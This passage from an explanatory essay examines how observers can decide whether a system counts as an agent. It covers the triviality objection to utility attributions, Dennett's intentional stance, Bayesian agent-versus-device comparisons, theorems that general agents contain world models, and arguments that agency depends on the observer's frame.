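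Rohin Shah applied the objection to utilities over whole histories in a 2018 essay, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. His utility function assigns 1 to any history in which the system follows its policy throughout, and 0 to any other history. One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Under this utility function, the robot's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and nobody can use it as a money pump, because its utility depends only on whether it keeps twitching. The axioms therefore can't distinguish it from a robot that is trying to achieve something.

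The objection is weaker if utilities may depend only on the present state. Suppose a robot on a ring of cells can step clockwise or stay put, and always steps. If some cells had higher utility than others, the robot would do better to go to the best cell and stay there. Constant stepping is therefore optimal only if all the cells have equal utility, in which case staying put is just as good. An observer who considers only utilities over cells can conclude that the robot isn't trying to reach any particular cell. But if the state also includes the robot's previous cell, the observer can assign higher utility to having just moved, which makes stepping uniquely optimal.

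Excluding contrived utilities still leaves many ordinary ones that fit the same behaviour. With γ = 0.9, the delivery robot's policy of working in High and charging in Low is still optimal if each charge reduces its reward by up to about 2.3 points. Its behaviour therefore doesn't show whether its utility penalises charging.

An observer might hope to settle such cases by choosing the simplest explanation. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that simplicity isn't enough if the agent may make mistakes. Behaviour then depends on both a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns reward functions into policies. The delivery robot's behaviour fits at least three combinations:

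| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 for each parcel | Chooses the best policy |
| −1 for each parcel | Chooses the worst policy |
| 0 for everything | Works in High and charges in Low, whatever the reward |

The first two descriptions differ by little more than a pair of minus signs. They are about equally simple, so we can't use simplicity to decide whether the robot wants to deliver parcels or hates delivering them and gets every decision wrong. The third description may be the shortest, because it needs no method for finding a good policy. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer also has to make assumptions about what counts as a mistake, because the observer can't infer this from behaviour alone.

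### When a goal is the better explanation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we call a system an agent when it is useful to treat it as one. He distinguished three stances we can take to predict what something will do. In the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its make-up. In the design stance, we assume it will do what it was built to do. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and work out what it should do, given the beliefs and desires we attribute to it.

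*Agents and Devices* applies this idea to a falling stone, a thermostat and a computer that plays Go. Newton's laws explain why the stone's path is a parabola, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. The thermostat is a borderline case because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The Go program AlphaGo includes a network that can play well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this network is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts many of its moves.

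The weakness of Dennett's proposal is that usefulness depends on the observer. A being that could calculate the path of every particle would never need the intentional stance. In his 1981 essay *True Believers*, Dennett replied that such a being would still miss real patterns in human behaviour, which only the intentional stance reveals. But this leaves open how strong a pattern has to be.

*Agents and Devices* turns the comparison into a calculation, in which "agents" pursue goals but sometimes make mistakes and "devices" follow mechanical rules. Starting from even odds, the probability that a system is an agent, given a record of its behaviour, is

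P(agent | record) = G / (G + D)

G is the average probability that the agent hypotheses assign to the system's outputs, with more weight on the more plausible hypotheses, and D is the same average for the device hypotheses.

In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons. A device chooses its direction using only its last move and what is in front of it. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of D and of G for each path, so a lower figure means a better explanation.

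| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns when it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

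The direct path to the magenta balloon is about 940 times as probable under the agent hypotheses as under the device hypotheses. The triangle on its way to the blue balloon also counts as an agent, despite its detours, because that balloon is hard to reach without trying. Neither explanation fits the random path well, and the probability that the triangle is a device in that case is 0.92.

These results depend on which hypotheses the observer allows. In another experiment, the triangle heads for the magenta balloon but turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. If each agent may have only one goal, the figures are 64.5 for a device and 92.1 for an agent, so the triangle counts as a device. If agents may change their goals, the agent figure falls to 30.3 and the same path becomes strong evidence of agency. Similarly, the triangle that turns at walls might be better described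 as an agent if "avoid walls" were among the possible goals.

*Agents and Devices* also describes a version that considers every rule a computer could follow and gives shorter programs more weight. An agent's planning method and goal can be written as one program from inputs to outputs, so every agent is also a device with a slightly longer description. If the planning method takes 1,000 bits, the agent explanation's advantage can never exceed about 1,000 bits, however long the record of behaviour. The paper also considers penalising devices for slow calculations. But if agents can still plan without a similar penalty, everything may look like an agent, so the paper suggests counting the length of each goal's description twice to compensate. The observer's prior assumptions therefore affect the answer even when the list of programs is complete.

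*Measuring Goal-Directedness* instead scores how well a proposed goal predicts the system's choices. It compares the system with a range of maximisers, from one that acts at random to one that always takes the best action. The score is how much better the best-fitting maximiser predicts the choices than random guessing does.

Suppose a mouse can see whether some cheese is on its left or its right, and each is equally likely. If the mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time, the best-fitting maximiser does too, and it predicts the mouse's choices better than guessing by about 0.53 bits per choice, which is the mouse's score. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit. A mouse that always turns right scores 0 for the goal of finding cheese, because it finds the cheese only half the time.

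This measure gives the zero reward a score of 0, because a goal that makes all outcomes equally good predicts behaviour no better than random guessing. But the mouse that always turns right still gets the full 1 bit for the goal of turning right. To avoid this, the observer has to decide which variables a goal may refer to.

### Consistent beliefs

An observer who can look inside a system can also check whether its internal states behave like beliefs. Biehl and Virgo demonstrate their consistency test on a machine derived from a problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number, m, between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if m is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise, and each input changes m according to a fixed formula. For example, if m is 0.5, it becomes 0.648 after input 1 and 0.12 after input 2.

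These numbers make sense if m is the probability that some hidden state is 1 instead of 2. In Biehl and Virgo's reading, when the machine outputs 2, the next hidden state is 1 with probability 0.5 if the present one is 1, and with probability 0.4 if it is 2. Starting from m = 0.5, the predicted probability of 1 is therefore 0.45. Input 1 then has a probability of 0.9 if the new hidden state is 1 and 0.4 if it is 2. By Bayes' rule, receiving input 1 raises the probability to

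(0.9 × 0.45) / (0.9 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.55) = 0.405 / 0.625 = 0.648

The machine's outputs also match the optimal policy for Sondik's problem, so the machine and this reading together count as an agent.

The test puts strict limits on each reading but excludes few machines. For any machine whose inputs fully determine how its state changes, we can let the hidden state be a copy of the machine's own state, treat the inputs as random, and give a reward of 1 for whatever output the machine produces in each state. In this reading the machine is always certain of the hidden state, consistent with Bayes' rule, and its outputs are optimal. Biehl and Virgo don't require a reading to be informative, so the triviality objection still applies.

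In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) reach a similar result using only a system's inputs and outputs. They describe a goal and an environment together as a "teleo-environment", in which success may occur at any step but the system can't observe it. A system is optimal if it maximises the probability that success occurs at least once. The environment represents the beliefs an observer attributes to the system, and needn't resemble the system's real surroundings.

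They find that a behaviour is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic. For any deterministic behaviour, there is a teleo-environment in which a single departure from it makes success impossible. A system that randomises can't be uniquely optimal because, as in the coin game, randomising gains nothing.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) give the proofs in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* and question whether the approach in *Agents and Devices* can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. A defender can reply that the approach compares how well explanations predict behaviour, rather than testing whether some goal fits it. But this comparison requires prior views about which goals and rules are plausible, and the theorem doesn't provide them.

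The framework still restricts how an observer may update the beliefs attributed to a system. Suppose a system gains nothing from succeeding more than once. It has a 90% chance of succeeding at its first step and can't tell whether it did. At the next step, action A would bring success if the first step succeeded, but only action B would if the first step failed. The system should choose B, because that guarantees at least one success. An observer who says that the system is 90% sure it has succeeded, and that it wants to succeed at the next step, would wrongly predict A. McGregor and colleagues show that the observer can avoid this error by updating the system's beliefs as though it had not yet succeeded, which they call "value-laden filtering".

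This method doesn't work for every system with limited memory. For example, the absent-minded driver's best plan is to randomise, and no attribution of beliefs updated in this way fits that plan. McGregor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework can't rank attributions. An observer can always say that a system believes it will fail unless it does exactly what it does, but this is rarely a useful explanation. They suspect that ranking attributions will depend on considering the limits on a system's resources.

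### Inferring a model from competence

In the tests so far, the observer can choose both the goal and the transition model to suit the behaviour. Fixing one of them in advance makes the other easier to identify. Planning uses a model and a goal to find a policy, while inverse reinforcement learning uses a model and a policy to find a goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) addresses the remaining case, using a goal and a policy to find the model.

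They consider an agent that can be given many different goals. Each goal is either a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching a certain state, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent must be able to observe the state, and it must not randomise. The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities must not change, and it must be possible to get from any state to any other. For every goal, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the highest probability that any policy could achieve. An observer can then use the agent's choices to calculate an estimate, P̂, of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

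|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to offer the agent goals that it can achieve in two ways and see which it chooses. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, has a version with particularly simple goals. Suppose the delivery robot has a 30% chance, unknown to the observer, of going flat each time it works in Low. In the original model nothing leads out of Flat, which breaks one of the conditions, so suppose that somebody now rescues flat robots. The robot starts in High, and its goal is to do either of the following:

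- Charge at the first step, then have the battery go flat the next time it works in Low.
- Work at the first step, then have the battery survive the next four times it works in Low.

The first option has a probability of 0.3 and the second 0.7⁴ = 0.24, so the robot starts by charging. If the second option requires only three survivals, its probability is 0.343, and the robot starts by working. The observer doesn't know the probability of going flat, p, but can infer from the first choice that p is at least (1 − p)⁴ and from the second that it is at most (1 − p)³, so p is between 0.276 and 0.318. More demanding goals would narrow the range.

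With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.04, the error under Richens and colleagues' formula is at most 0.094 for goals with up to 50 subgoals and 0.0094 for goals with up to 5,000. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could reveals the probability to within 0.03 if it can handle goals with 5,000 subgoals. But an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next state needn't have learned the probabilities. Its choices can show which of two actions is more likely to succeed, but not how likely either is.

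Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. None of the agents met the theorem's requirement, because each failed completely at some goals. The average error in the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate we would expect from the theorem. A low average failure rate was enough for the method to work, at least in this small environment.

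Cifuentes extends the result to agents that randomise, if δ is below 1/2. The limit is needed because an agent that always tosses a fair coin to choose between two options achieves at least half of the best probability, yet its choices reveal nothing. The result also holds when the agent can't fully observe the state, which Cifuentes finds counterintuitive. Even if all states look the same to it, an optimal agent has to "know" how likely each transition is. This is because the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it wouldn't always need this knowledge.

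This approach is much less exposed to the triviality objection. The experimenter chooses the goals in advance and measures success in the real environment, so a rock fails because it does the same thing whatever goal it is given. Richens and colleagues contrast their theorem with results like Savage's, which derive beliefs and utilities from preferences. We may be able to fit a utility function and a model to a system that acts at random, but this wouldn't show that it has learned anything about its environment. Richens and colleagues make a similar criticism of the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which supposedly shows that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. The "model" in that theorem is a deterministic policy, which could prescribe the same action in every state.

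The theorem covers fewer systems than the definition of an agent does. It doesn't apply to an ordinary thermostat, which can only do one task. Richens and colleagues also acknowledge that it shows only that the transition probabilities can be calculated from the policy, not that the agent uses them to plan. A huge table listing the best action for every goal and history would meet the theorem's conditions. A sceptic could add that the goals in the proof are close to being questions about probabilities, so it isn't surprising that good performance reveals those probabilities. In Cifuentes's proof for partly hidden states, an optimal agent can choose its first action carefully and then move at random.

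The method can also recover a model that is wrong. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, an observer can recover that model from its choices with the same accuracy. If a robot believed that working in Low flattens its battery one time in fifty, the observer would recover a probability of about 0.02, whatever the true probability was.

### Whose goals they are

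In Richens and colleagues' experiments, people choose the goals. Some theorists argue that a system whose goals come entirely from outside isn't really an agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* draws four conditions for agency largely from a 2009 paper by Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde:

1. Individuality: a boundary separates the system from its surroundings.
2. Source of action: the system's actions originate in the system itself.
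3. Normativity: the system has goals or norms that regulate its interactions with the environment.
4. Adaptivity: the system adjusts what it does in pursuit of those goals.

Barandiaran and his colleagues hold that the norms have to arise from the system's own organisation. A bacterium that can't find food eventually dies, so finding food matters for its own survival. If a thermostat lets a room get cold, the occupants suffer but the thermostat is unaffected. On this view, keeping the room warm is the occupants' goal rather than the thermostat's.

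Russell and Subramanian also place the goal outside the agent, but don't regard this as a defect. In their theory, the utility function is "external to the agent and its environment" and defines the problem the designer has to solve. The agent may or may not contain a representation of this function. They describe an agent as any physical entity we want to view in terms of its perceptions and actions.

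The triviality objection doesn't affect this prescriptive use of utility, because nobody infers the utility function from the behaviour. But maximising expected utility is then only a standard for judging agents, as it was for Russell and Norvig. Someone could still view a rock as an agent, though it would be a poor one for almost any purpose.

Dennett rejected the idea that an outside origin makes a goal less real. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argued that evolution gave people their purposes much as engineers give machines theirs. If an outside origin disqualifies the thermostat's goal, it seems to disqualify many of ours. A defender of Barandiaran's conditions can reply that it matters what sustains the goal now, not where it came from. The bacterium's search for food helps keep it alive, whereas most thermostats would last just as long if they failed to keep the room warm.

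This distinction fits bacteria well but gives odd results for machines. A delivery robot keeps itself running by charging its battery, so charging might be its own goal, while delivering parcels is its owner's. If the owner scraps robots that miss deliveries, delivering parcels also helps to keep the robot running. Delivery could then count as the robot's own goal, even though its program and behaviour have not changed. A defender of the distinction could avoid this by requiring a system to produce and repair its own parts, as a bacterium does. That would exclude nearly all present machines, however well they pursue their goals.

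### Agency relative to a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* bases its claim that agency is relative on the argument that each of the four conditions depends on a choice the observer makes. The paper calls the four choices together a "reference frame". For a thermostat, they could be as follows:

| Condition | What the observer chooses | One possible choice | Another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality | A boundary | The thermostat alone | The thermostat and the heater |
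| Source of action | Causal variables | Leave out the designer | Include the designer |
| Normativity | Which goals are meaningful | Any goal that fits | Only goals that improve predictions |
| Adaptivity | Which changes count | The output changes with the temperature | The rule changes with experience |

The argument about individuality relies partly on Jiang's result that an agent's optimal policy can depend on where its boundary lies. A natural objection is that a different boundary picks out a different system. Whether a thermostat is an agent and whether a thermostat with its heater is an agent are separate questions, and both could have definite answers. The paper addresses this objection and bases its argument on all four conditions.

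The paper illustrates the source of action by contrasting a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball with a bird flapping its wings. The energy that moves the wall comes from the ball and its operator, whereas the bird's movement seems to originate in the bird. To make this distinction precise, the paper uses the causal test in *Discovering Agents*, whose result depends on the variables in the model. Some choices of variables are better than others, so the result can change because the model has improved rather than because of an arbitrary choice. For example, if leaving out the designer hides the reason a thermostat's rule would change, an experiment can reveal the omission.

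The argument about normativity repeats the triviality objection. In the paper's example, a broken thermostat always sets the room to 20°, and we could say that this is its goal. We could also say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. An observer needs a further principle to dismiss such goals as meaningless, such as Dennett's requirement that attributing a goal be useful.

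For adaptivity, the paper cites Lotfi Zadeh's 1963 observation that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A thermostat's output varies with the temperature, but the rule that produces the output stays the same. Whether the thermostat adapts therefore depends on whether we mean a change in output or a change in the rule. The word "adaptive" seems to be ambiguous, rather than the facts varying between observers, because everyone can agree on whether the thermostat adapts once we specify which change we mean.

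Agency can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. A passenger's speed is different relative to the train and to the ground, but everyone can agree on both speeds and convert one into the other. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* doesn't yet provide a way to convert between frames. Its argument is philosophical, and it leaves a mathematical definition of frames, a formal proof and rules for choosing between frames to later work. So two observers who disagree about whether the thermostat is an agent can identify the choices they disagree on, but may have no way to decide between those choices.

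Checking whether a verdict holds under many reasonable frames could reduce the disagreement. A mouse that finds cheese wherever we hide it would count as goal-directed under a wide range of assumptions about its goals and mistakes. A rock would count only if we constructed its goals from its behaviour. The thermostat would fall between them, which matches Dennett's view that it is a borderline case.

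The paper suggests choosing frames by how well they predict or explain, but the observer still has choices to make. The triangle that changed balloons counted as a device when each agent could have only one goal, and as an agent when goals could change. Allowing changes of goal predicted its path by far the best, which is a good reason to prefer that frame for this triangle. But this one case doesn't show how readily to allow such changes in general, and an observer who allows a new goal at every step can explain any path.
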